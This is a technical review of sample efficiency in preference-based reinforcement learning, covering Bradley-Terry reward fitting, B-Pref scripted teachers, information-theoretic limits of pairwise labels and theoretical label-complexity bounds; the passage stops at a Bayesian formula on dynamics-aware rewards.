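# Sample efficiency of preference-based reinforcement learning and the role of dynamics-aware reward models

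## Learning a reward from pairwise choices

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent when nobody can write its goal as a formula. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which clip in each pair is better. A program then fits a reward function that would explain the answers, and the agent trains on that function as if it were the real one. The person's time is scarce, so much of the research looks for ways to train a good agent with fewer answers. One approach is to use a dynamics-aware reward model, which builds knowledge of the environment into the learned reward function so that its features reflect both the action and what it leads to.

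### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with rewards

Take a simulated walking robot. At each time step the agent observes a state *s* (the angles and speeds of the joints, say) and picks an action *a* (how hard to drive each joint). The rule by which it picks is its policy. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and this rule of change is the dynamics of the environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also hands back a number, the reward *r*(*s*, *a*). A run of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

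$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. The reward *r* is the algorithm's only information about the task, so it must specify everything the designer wants.

It is hard to write a reward function that captures the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which. Hand-written rewards can fail even for walking. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged walker trained on the hand-written reward of a standard benchmark reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. A walker with the same body learned to use both legs when it was trained on 200 answers from a human trainer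 instead of that reward.

A person can also teach an agent by demonstrating the task, but not when the agent's body has many joints and looks nothing like a human's. Scoring every step as the agent learns is impractical because deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Scoring only selected clips would take less time, but people do not use numerical scales consistently. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get from people than consistent scores. They also tested whether using comparisons made learning worse, by fitting one reward function to comparisons and another to the true scores of the same kind of clip. On simulated robots the comparisons worked much better, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. On Atari games neither was consistently better. Each comparison provides little information, a drawback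 that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weigh against its lower bias and greater consistency.

### The training loop

Most current methods share the same cycle.

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy, which at the outset is close to random.
2. The program stores each transition (state, action, next state) in a replay buffer.
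3. Every few thousand steps the program cuts segments of equal length out of the stored experience and pairs them up, either at random or by some rule for finding informative pairs.
4. A labeller watches both segments and picks one, or calls a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared. The program throws away the last kind of answer.
5. The program fits a reward function, normally a small neural network written r̂, to all the answers so far.
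6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the sum of r̂, and the cycle starts again.

The saving comes from the gap between steps 5 and 6. Once fitted, r̂ gives a reward for every state and action the agent meets, including the great majority that no person saw. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people saw less than 1% of the agent's experience.

Collecting labels repeatedly during training also matters, because early segments show an agent flailing, and a reward function fitted to judgements of those segments may be wrong about competent behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. But collecting labels throughout training means that the reward keeps changing while the policy is learning from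 it. This affects algorithms that reuse old experience most, because the rewards stored with that experience go out of date. PEBBLE therefore recomputes all the stored rewards after each update to the reward model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Step 5 needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and answers, which are choices. Nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two segments. The model takes the probability of preferring the first to be

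$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the summed rewards of the two segments, this probability equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))), a logistic function of the difference. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

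The program then chooses r̂ to make the observed answers probable, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + y_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs, and (*y*₁, *y*₂) is (1, 0) if the labeller chose the first segment, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie.

Suppose the current r̂ gives one segment a total of 3 and the other a total of 2. Since *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*² about 7.4, the predicted probability of choosing the first is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. If the labeller chooses the first, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and fitting raises the first total and lowers the second. If the labeller chooses the second, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and fitting moves the totals in the opposite directions by a good deal more. If the labeller reports a tie, the loss is 0.81.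 The minimum loss for a tie is 0.69, which occurs when the totals are equal.

Totals of 103 and 102 would have given the same figures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, points out that the likelihood depends only on differences in reward, so the labels cannot fix its absolute level. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no predicted preference as long as the segments are equally long. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because every trajectory gains the same amount. Where an agent can end an episode early, the constant would determine whether continuing or stopping gives more reward. The scale of r̂ can also grow during training. Even though the model agrees with the labeller in the example, the loss is still 0.31, so training keeps widening the gap between the totals, and with a labeller who never errs it could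 do so forever. Implementations therefore limit the scale. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a constant spread, and later programs commonly squash the network's output into a fixed range.

The formula also implies that mistakes vanish as the difference between segments grows, but real labellers sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps predictions at 0.95 and lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71. A deeper assumption is that people judge a segment by its summed reward. Some researchers argue that they judge it by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available.

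### Where the method came from

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups, led by Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng, independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The first versions used comparisons to improve a policy directly. Akrour's group soon moved to learning a simple reward, a weighted sum of hand-coded features, on problems with about four degrees of freedom. Their labellers compared whole trajectories.

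In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought the method to deep networks. They replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks and the whole trajectories with clips of one to two seconds, and tested the method on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games played from the screen image. With 700 human labels per task, they came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on most of the eight robot tasks. The seven Atari games took 5,500 labels each, with more mixed results; on Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, with 900 labels in under an hour. Labellers took three to five seconds per answer. These label counts are now mostly of historical interest, and some later methods aim for 50 labels on a walking task.

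The same Bradley-Terry loss has since become the standard way to train reward models for language models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general treatment separate from the 2026 statistical overview. For language models, the two items compared are written answers to a prompt. This research is usually called "reinforcement learning from human feedback", which Kaufmann and colleagues treat as a broader term than "preference-based reinforcement learning" because it also covers ratings, corrections and other kinds of feedback.

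### Two kinds of efficiency

"Sample efficiency" can mean label efficiency, which is how well the agent performs for a given number of preference labels, or interaction efficiency, which is how well it performs for a given number of steps in the environment. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in its title to refer mainly to labels, while most of the reinforcement learning literature uses it to refer to steps. *PEBBLE* distinguishes "feedback-efficiency" from "sample-efficiency", and *SENIOR* (2025) distinguishes feedback-efficiency from exploration-efficiency.

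An Atari run in the 2017 experiments used 5,500 labels and 50 million time steps, or roughly 9,000 steps per label. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, count steps and comparisons separately because comparisons often cost more. For an algorithm with access to a simulator, they prove that the number of steps needed to find a near-optimal policy grows at most with the cube of the episode length, and the number of comparisons grows at most with its square. The other factors in the two bounds are the same.

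Whether it is more useful to save labels or environment steps depends on what each costs. Christiano and colleagues calculated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour, for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings in labels already had diminishing returns. These figures are for a simulated environment and labellers who need no expertise. If the labeller is a surgeon, labels again make up most of the cost. Steps also become expensive when the agent is a physical robot, and *UBP2* (2026) notes that collecting them may be impractical in high-risk settings.

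The two kinds of efficiency can be traded for each other, so treating them as one is misleading. *UBP2* lists earlier methods that save labels by relying on stored transitions, human demonstrations or a pretrained dynamics model, all obtained before the first preference query. A graph with the number of labels on the horizontal axis shows the saving but not these resources. The two kinds of efficiency can also improve together. Lee and colleagues argue that an algorithm that learns slowly from its steps also wastes labels, and they got better results with fewer labels by switching to one that reuses past experience.

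### How researchers test these methods

Most experiments use a scripted teacher, because having people label every variant of every algorithm would be slow and researchers can't look up the reward a person had in mind. The researchers take a task that already has a reward function, hide that function from the agent, and have a program use it to answer the pairwise questions. They can then measure the trained agent by the hidden reward. However, *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) warns against treating scripted and human answers as interchangeable.

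The tasks come mainly from two collections. The DeepMind Control Suite has simulated bodies that learn to move, such as a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a running "cheetah". Meta-World has a simulated robot arm that does things like press a button or sweep an object into a target, and performance there is usually measured by success rate. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) combined two tasks from each into a benchmark. The agent receives exact readings of its body and surroundings instead of camera images, and the hidden reward gives a signal at every step. Both choices make the tasks easier, so good scores don't show how a method would perform with pixels or rare rewards. The main tests allow 500 to 2,000 labels for the moving bodies, but 10,000 or 20,000 for the robot arm. At four seconds per answer, a person would need about 22 hours to give 20,000 labels.

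B-Pref was useful because it included imperfect teachers. Most earlier tests had used a teacher that never makes mistakes. The six versions of the teacher are as follows, under the names that Metcalf and colleagues use.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher true summed reward |
| Skip | As oracle, but discards the pair if neither segment reaches a threshold |
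| Myopic | As oracle, but each step counts only 0.9 times as much as the step after it |
| Equal | As oracle, but calls a tie if the two sums are closer than a threshold |
| Mistake | As oracle, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Noisy | Draws its answer at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the true reward |

For the myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about two thirds of the weight. The noisy teacher's error rate depends on the size of the rewards in the task, while the mistake teacher is wrong one time in ten regardless. When the true rewards of two segments sum to 3 and 2, the noisy teacher picks the worse segment 27% of the time. When they sum to 30 and 20, it almost never does.

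Wrong answers did the most harm in B-Pref. The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, and often poorly with mistake and noisy. On the quadruped, allowing ties or skipped questions even improved results over the oracle, which must pick a winner however small the difference. Results do not always carry over between papers, because papers define the teachers differently. The skip teacher of Metcalf and colleagues discards a random 10% of pairs, which only reduces the amount of data, whereas the B-Pref version removes pairs in which neither segment shows anything worth preferring.

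To put different tasks on one scale, B-Pref divides by what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{true return of the agent trained on the learned reward}}{\text{true return of an agent trained on the true reward}}$$

A value of 0.5 means that learning from comparisons achieved half the performance of learning from the true reward. The value can exceed 1 because the denominator is what one algorithm achieved in a limited number of steps, not the best possible performance. A learned reward may be easier to learn from than the true one. In the driving game Enduro, the true reward comes from overtaking other cars, which an agent exploring at random seldom manages. Human labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the true reward.

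Averaging can also raise the ratio. Metcalf and colleagues compute it at each point in training and report the mean. For example, an agent that earns 300 early on, when the baseline earns 200, and 800 at the end, when the baseline earns 900, has ratios of 1.5 and 0.89. Its normalised return is 1.19, although it finished behind the baseline. Several methods in their results score 1.10 on the quadruped with 500 labels, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 over ten runs. This is decent evidence that, on this task, those methods do about as well as training on the true reward, but only weak evidence that they do better.

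## Why yes-or-no comparisons teach so little

The benchmark tests allow an algorithm 500 to 20,000 answers to learn tasks that a person could explain in a sentence. Each answer teaches so little for several reasons. It carries at most one bit and does not show which steps of a segment earned the preference. Some differences between reward functions never affect any answer. Answers about old behaviour also become less useful as the policy improves. These problems call for different remedies, and knowing the dynamics helps with some of them much more than with others.

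### How much one answer can carry

Information theory measures an answer by how uncertain it was beforehand. If the learner expects the labeller to choose the first segment with probability *p*, the answer carries on average

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.47 when it is 0.9 and about 0.08 when it is 0.99. Asking whether a walking robot is better than one lying on its back may therefore teach a twelfth as much as a question whose answer could go either way.

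Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, such as forward speed, torso height and energy use, and the learner needs each weight to within one part in 32, which takes 5 bits. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible rewards. Each answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so finding the right one takes at least 100 answers, even if every answer is reliable and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the learner could already predict each answer with 90% confidence, the minimum would rise to 213, and at 99% confidence to about 1,240.

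These figures assume that all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the reward, but some of it may come from the labeller. When the labeller has to choose between two equally good segments, the answer is random. The formula gives it a value of 1 bit, but the learner gains no information about the reward. The useful information is what remains after subtracting the labeller's own randomness. A labeller who errs one time in ten supplies at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per answer, so distinguishing between the same 2¹⁰⁰ rewards takes at least 188 answers.

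Offering more possible answers would raise the limit on how much each comparison can teach. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the labeller choose among four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable because each wins on a different goal. Four options can carry up to 2 bits, and "incomparable" shows where two goals conflict, information that most programs discard. But the model is harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more goals, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a convex loss, so the fitting can get stuck in a poor solution.

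Counting bits gives only the minimum number of answers needed, and that minimum is low, since 100 answers at four seconds each take less than seven minutes. A neural network raises the minimum because it can represent far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ reward functions that 100 answers can distinguish. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) point out in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* that one binary label for a whole episode also loses the size and timing of the rewards.

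### Every step gets the same credit

The loss of timing follows directly from the Bradley-Terry loss. Take a pair in which the labeller preferred the first segment, and write *P* for the probability that the model gave to that answer. The loss is −log *P*, and its derivative with respect to the preferred segment's total *R*₁ is −(1 − *P*). Because *R*₁ is a plain sum of the predicted rewards, each step's reward enters it with weight 1. For every step *t*, therefore,

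$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)} = -(1-P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)} = +(1-P)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on *t*. If the totals are 3 and 2, so that *P* is 0.73, fitting pushes the predicted reward up by 0.27 times the learning rate at each of the 50 steps of the preferred segment, and down by the same amount at each step of the other.

A robot arm waves about for 49 steps and then presses a button, and a labeller prefers this to 50 steps of standing still. The simplest reward model has one number each for waving, pressing and standing still, all starting at zero. *P* is then 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.01, each step in the preferred clip raises the reward for its action by 0.005. Waving occurs 49 times, so its reward rises to 0.245. The reward for pressing the button rises to only 0.005, so an agent trained on this reward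 model would wave instead of pressing the button.

Further labels can correct the error. Suppose the same segment, with 49 steps of waving and one of pressing, is compared with 50 steps of waving. The updates from 49 waving steps on each side cancel, and what remains raises the reward for pressing and lowers the reward for waving. Credit assignment therefore depends on pairs that differ in one important respect and little else, and random pairs rarely do. In a neural network, an update to one step's reward also affects similar-looking steps, which helps if they deserve similar rewards and hurts otherwise. Some methods covered later use a predictive model to divide credit unevenly among the steps.

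### Rewards that no comparison can tell apart

The Bradley-Terry formula does not determine the absolute level of the reward. Xu and colleagues note that standard methods such as Q-learning therefore cannot be used directly, because they estimate how much reward will follow each action, and the labels are consistent with any offset in those estimates. The usual solution is to compare everything with a fixed reference. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), the labeller compares every new trajectory with a single fixed trajectory. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses rollouts of a fixed reference policy and states its guarantees for predicted comparison probabilities, which an offset does not affect.

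The scale of the reward is also ambiguous. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe the labeller by a number β for how deliberate the choices are:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta (R_1 - R_2))}$$

At β = 0 the labeller answers at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the better segment approaches 1. This probability depends only on the product of β and the reward gap, so a gap of 1 with β = 1 gives 0.73, as does a gap of 10 with β = 0.1. However many labels are collected, they cannot show whether the reward gap is small and the labeller reliable, or the gap is large and the labeller unreliable.

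An unknown β is harmless if it stays constant, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. It causes errors if β varies because the labeller pays more attention to some segments than to others. Suppose the true gap is 2 for two kinds of pair, but β is 1 for one kind and 0.25 for the other. The labeller picks the better segment 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. A program that assumes β = 1 throughout will infer gaps of 2 and 0.5, so it will underestimate the gap for pairs the labeller judged carelessly.

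Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the labeller never errs, or if the link function (the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities) is unknown. For example, a perfect labeller ranks three outcomes worth 0, *m* and 1 in the same order whether *m* is 0.1 or 0.9. But an agent choosing between *m* for certain and a fair gamble between 0 and 1 should gamble when *m* is 0.1 and refuse when *m* is 0.9. A noisy labeller's error rate would distinguish the two cases, because people confuse close outcomes more often than distant ones.

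Xu and colleagues give a related example in which one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a perfect labeller prefers the second in 90% of comparisons. They also show that, with perfect labellers, three policies can beat one another in a circle, so none beats both of the others.

These failures arise when the environment is random. If the dynamics and the starting state are fixed, the agent needs only the best trajectory, and a ranking is enough to find it. Most of the simulated robots in the benchmarks nearly meet these conditions, which helps explain why agents do well with an error-free scripted teacher. Even without noise, comparing summed rewards also gives some information about their size. If a segment with two middling steps beats one with a good step and a bad step, *m* must be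 above 0.5.

### Old labels and new behaviour

Labels describe the behaviour that the labeller saw, and training moves the policy away from it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, express the cost through a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{d^{\text{new}}_t(s,a)}{d^{\text{old}}_t(s,a)}$$

Here *d*ₜ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that a policy reaches state *s* at step *t* and takes action *a*. If the robot was upright at a given step in 1% of the labelled trajectories and is upright at that step in 80% of the new ones, *C* is at least 80. The possible error in the new policy's estimated return is proportional to √(*C*/*n*), where *n* is the number of labels, so the same guarantee takes at least 80 times as many labels as for a policy that behaves like the old one. If the old policy never stood up and the new one does, *C* is infinite and there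 is no guarantee.

Most earlier analyses of preference learning used the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories, which can be far larger. For example, an agent might move through a chain of 50 states, with two actions at each that both lead to the same next state. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always takes the better action, each good action is twice as common as before, so *C* is 2, but the complete sequence of good actions is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as common. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is the one that matters, up to factors polynomial in episode length. Their theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that one fixed policy produced all the labelled trajectories.

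The proof is difficult because a learned reward can get a trajectory's total right but its individual steps wrong, when early errors cancel later ones. The structure of the environment limits this cancellation. What happens after a state depends only on that state, so any route to it can be followed by any continuation. The errors can cancel in all these combinations only if every route to the state accumulates about the same error. States that the old policy visited often therefore constrain the reward before and after them, even though nobody labelled single steps.

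The chain is a favourable case because a bad action has no lasting effect. A walking robot, by contrast, can fall over after one wrong movement, so random behaviour almost never reaches the later states and *C* is huge even when measured step by step. Collecting labels throughout training keeps *C* smaller. In two benchmark environments, Agnihotri and colleagues compared methods that learn only from a fixed set of comparisons with their own method, which starts from the same kind of data and collects more. They found that the new comparisons were needed to reach the best policy.

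### How many comparisons an algorithm needs

Theorists ask how many labels will guarantee, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps in an episode. The bounds below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the number of labels needed grows but don't predict that number for a particular task.

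Xu and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each state, it tries two actions, follows each with the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and requests a comparison of the two resulting trajectories. Both trajectories start from the same state, so each comparison informs a single decision. The algorithm needs on the order of *H*²*SA*/ε² comparisons. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of *SA*/ε², so better methods could reduce the number by at most a factor of *H*².

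The result holds for problems with few enough states and actions to list, with returns scaled so the best policy earns at most 1. It also requires the better of two policies to win more than half of its comparisons with the other, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in their expected returns. Preferences must also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if policy X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z.

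Without a simulator that can start from any state, the agent has to reach a state before it can try actions there. The algorithm gives it an artificial reward of 1 for arriving, so learning to reach the state uses environment steps but no labels. Xu and colleagues analyse two versions. The first is designed to achieve the same accuracy at every state. The second works within a fixed budget and accepts lower accuracy at states that are hard to reach, but it requires a further assumption about how preference probabilities add up.

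| Version | Environment steps | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy at every state | *H*³*S*²*A*/ε³ + *S*⁴*AH*³/ε | *H*²*SA*/ε² |
| Fixed budget | *H*²*S*²*A*/ε² + *S*⁴*AH*³/ε | *HS*²*A*/ε² |

For 20 states, five steps and ε = 0.01, the fixed budget cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 25 but quadruples the number of comparisons. The saving in steps shrinks at lower accuracy because the second term in the steps column, which is the same for both versions, soon dominates. The comparison bound in this example is 5 million per action. In experiments on environments of about this size, Xu and colleagues allowed only two to eight episodes per state, and their method still beat two earlier ones. On a 4 × 4 grid with almost noiseless answers, it nearly always found the best route.

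### When preferences are no harder than rewards

Wang and colleagues put an interface between the labeller and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps all the reward functions that are still consistent with the labels. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether these candidates give roughly the same reward difference between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, it returns that difference without consulting the labeller. Otherwise, the labeller compares the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the proportion of wins into a reward difference and discards the candidates that do not fit.

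The algorithm then needs exactly as many environment steps as it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons is of the order of

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

where *g* is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate and α is the smallest slope of the link function. The quantity *d*_R is the eluder dimension of the set of candidate rewards. Roughly, it counts how often a new trajectory can expose a disagreement between candidates that nearly agreed on all the previous ones. For rewards that are weighted sums of *d* features it is about *d*.

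Since neither *d*_R nor α describes the dynamics, a complicated environment with a simple goal may need many steps but few labels. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the link function is known and nowhere flat, and that the learning algorithm tolerates small errors in reward. It also assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent. A person who sees the same pair a hundred times will probably give the same answer each time, so in practice many different people would have to answer each question.

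Another algorithm by Wang and colleagues, P-OMLE, learns the reward and the dynamics together instead of treating the learning algorithm as a black box. For comparisons of whole trajectories, the number of labels the interface needs grows with the cube of *d*_R. P-OMLE's bound grows only linearly with *d*_R, apart from a term for the size of the candidate set, but it also grows with the complexity of the dynamics, because P-OMLE requests a comparison in every round, even while it is still learning the dynamics. The linear bound also contains a factor of *H*² that the cubic one lacks. P-OMLE is therefore attractive when the goal is complicated, the dynamics are simple and episodes are short, while the interface uses fewer labels when the dynamics are complicated and the goal is simple.

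The slope α appears in nearly all these results and can be the largest factor in them. A logistic curve has slope 0.25 where the two returns are equal, 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Because the bound contains 1/α², raising the largest possible gap from 5 to 10 multiplies it by about 21,000. This is the information argument again, since at a gap of 10 the labeller's choice is almost certain and reveals little about the gap's size. Jia and colleagues describe the exponential dependence on the range of rewards as a basic property of the Bradley-Terry model that better proofs will not remove. However, these are worst-case bounds, and a program that can find pairs with similar returns avoids much of this increase.

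### Exploring before asking

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the exploration before the first question. Their algorithm, REGIME, explores the environment without any reward and fits a model of the dynamics. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a trajectory matters only through its feature totals. With the dynamics model, the program can predict the average totals φ(π) for any policy π without running it. It then picks the pair of policies that maximises

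$$\big(\phi(\pi^0) - \phi(\pi^1)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\phi(\pi^0) - \phi(\pi^1)\big)$$

where the matrix Σ records the differences between the pairs chosen so far. The inverse gives most weight to directions that earlier pairs have neglected. If those pairs differed mainly in speed, the next might differ in energy use. The agent runs all the chosen policies, people label the resulting pairs in one batch, and the program fits the reward and plans a policy.

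The number of labels grows with the square of the number of features, with 1/ε² and with a power of the episode length. It depends only on the complexity of the reward, "regardless of the underlying transition model". The dynamics model ensures that the questions cover every direction in which the reward could vary, but it does not reduce the reward's complexity.

Besides the linear reward, the theorem assumes Bradley-Terry answers, a limit on the total reward of a trajectory, and a way to learn the dynamics to high accuracy by exploration. Such methods exist for small finite problems and for some larger ones with simple structure. The drawback of the scheme is the number of steps needed to reach that accuracy. Pavlovic and colleagues add that searching over sets of policies, as REGIME does, is computationally infeasible for most problems. Labeling in a batch lets people work in parallel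 without waiting for the agent, and the same trajectories can be used to learn several rewards.

Zhan and colleagues also analyse questions about single actions instead of whole trajectories. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how much an action can gain or lose relative to the best policy, which may be far smaller than the total reward of a trajectory. This keeps the comparisons in the steep part of the logistic curve. However, the labeller must judge the long-run effect of one action, which is hard to do by watching a robot's joints.

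Letting a half-learned reward direct exploration is risky. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that fits a reward to the feedback so far and then explores wherever that reward looks promising. They show that the agent can get stuck in a region where it never collects the data needed to correct the reward, so in the worst case no finite number of episodes is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and the estimate of future returns together, looking for the most optimistic combination that fits the data. REGIME avoids it by exploring without a reward.

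### What one label per trajectory costs

Several results from 2025 and 2026 compare a single label for a whole trajectory with a reward for every step. Most start from numerical labels, such as a final score, then extend the analysis to comparisons.

For learning from a fixed dataset, Ren and Xie (2026) found in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* exactly how the number of trajectories needed depends on the episode length *H*. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and one noisy score per trajectory, a learner needs on the order of *H*⁴/ε² trajectories, and their algorithm achieves this up to logarithmic factors. When the learner sees a reward at every step, the best known lower bound is *H*³/ε². The upper bound assumes that the data cover the best policy's behaviour and that the candidate functions include the true reward and can represent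 the values computed from it.

Ren and Xie's hardest case is a chain with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the dynamics. A rough calculation shows why it requires so many labels. To judge the action at one step, the learner compares the average score of trajectories that took one action with the average of those that took the other. Scores range from 0 to *H*, so their noise can be of the order of *H*, and with *n* trajectories the comparison is accurate only to about *H*/√*n*. Mistakes of that size at all *H* steps add up to *H*²/√*n*, which falls to ε when *n* reaches *H*⁴/ε². Even a learner that knows the chain's dynamics perfectly can need this many labels.

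If the allowed shortfall is a fixed fraction of the maximum return, the bound grows with *H*² rather than *H*⁴. The return can be as large as *H*, so a shortfall of 10% of the maximum means ε = 0.1*H*, and the bound becomes 100*H*². Ren and Xie prove that learning from comparisons has the same leading dependence on *H*, multiplied by constants that depend on the Bradley-Terry curve between 0 and *H*. Because that curve flattens quickly, the constants may matter more than the exponent.

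For agents that explore as they learn, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of order *H*³/ε² episodes, multiplied by measures of how many different situations policies can reach and how large the set of candidate functions is. They scale returns to at most 1, so the exponents in the two papers are not directly comparable. The same rate holds for Bradley-Terry comparisons. Chen and colleagues again assume that the candidates include the true reward and the true values, and can represent the result of one step of planning from them.

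Despite both results, labels for whole trajectories can be much less useful than rewards for each step. Chen and colleagues construct a family of problems with only two steps and fully known dynamics, in which the reward depends on *d* hidden numbers. About *d*²/ε² episodes are enough when the learner sees a reward after each step. When it sees only the total, the number of episodes any algorithm needs grows exponentially in *d*. The problem is then as hard as searching for an unknown direction in *d*-dimensional space when the signal is zero unless the guess is already close. Comparisons are a weaker form of this feedback, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

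The assumption that the labeller adds up rewards also matters. Ren and Xie study an "all-success" score that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Any learner working from fixed data may then need on the order of 2^*H* trajectories, again with deterministic dynamics and good coverage, because almost every trajectory scores 0 and a score of 0 doesn't show which step failed. For 50 steps, that is about 10¹⁵ trajectories. A person who prefers one clip only because the robot finished the job, and sees no difference between two failures, is closer to this case than to the Bradley-Terry model of summed rewards.

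With continuous states, a learner also has to generalise between neighbouring states, and how well it can do so depends on smoothness. Pavlovic and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry answers, one label per episode, and a reward and dynamics that vary smoothly between similar states and actions. They guarantee that the policies' average shortfall goes to zero as the number of labels *K* grows, at a rate between *K*⁰ and *K*^(−1/2) depending on how smooth the functions are. In a fairly rough case the rate is *K*^(−1/12), so halving the guaranteed shortfall takes 4,096 times as many labels. In a very smooth case it can take six times as many.

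More labellers help only if their errors differ. Shi and colleagues assume *M* labellers who each answer once per episode. Over *K* episodes, each labeller's answer probabilities deviate from an ideal labeller's by at most ω in total. Their algorithm's total shortfall is on the order of √(*K*/*M*) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. With 10,000 episodes, the first term is 100 for one labeller and 50 for four. If ω is also 50, an average of half a percentage point per answer, the two terms are equal at four labellers, and adding more helps little. An algorithm that treats all the answers as unbiased can do much worse, with a shortfall that grows like ω√*K*.

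### When knowledge of the dynamics saves labels

Bayes' rule shows how the dynamics can and cannot affect the number of labels. Let *D* stand for all the labels and transitions collected so far. The probability of a reward *r* and dynamics *P* given these data is

$$p(r, P \mid D) \;\propto\; p(r, P)\; \prod_i \Pr(y_i \mid \sigma^1_i, \sigma^2_i, r)\; \prod_j P(s'_j \mid s_j, a_j)$$

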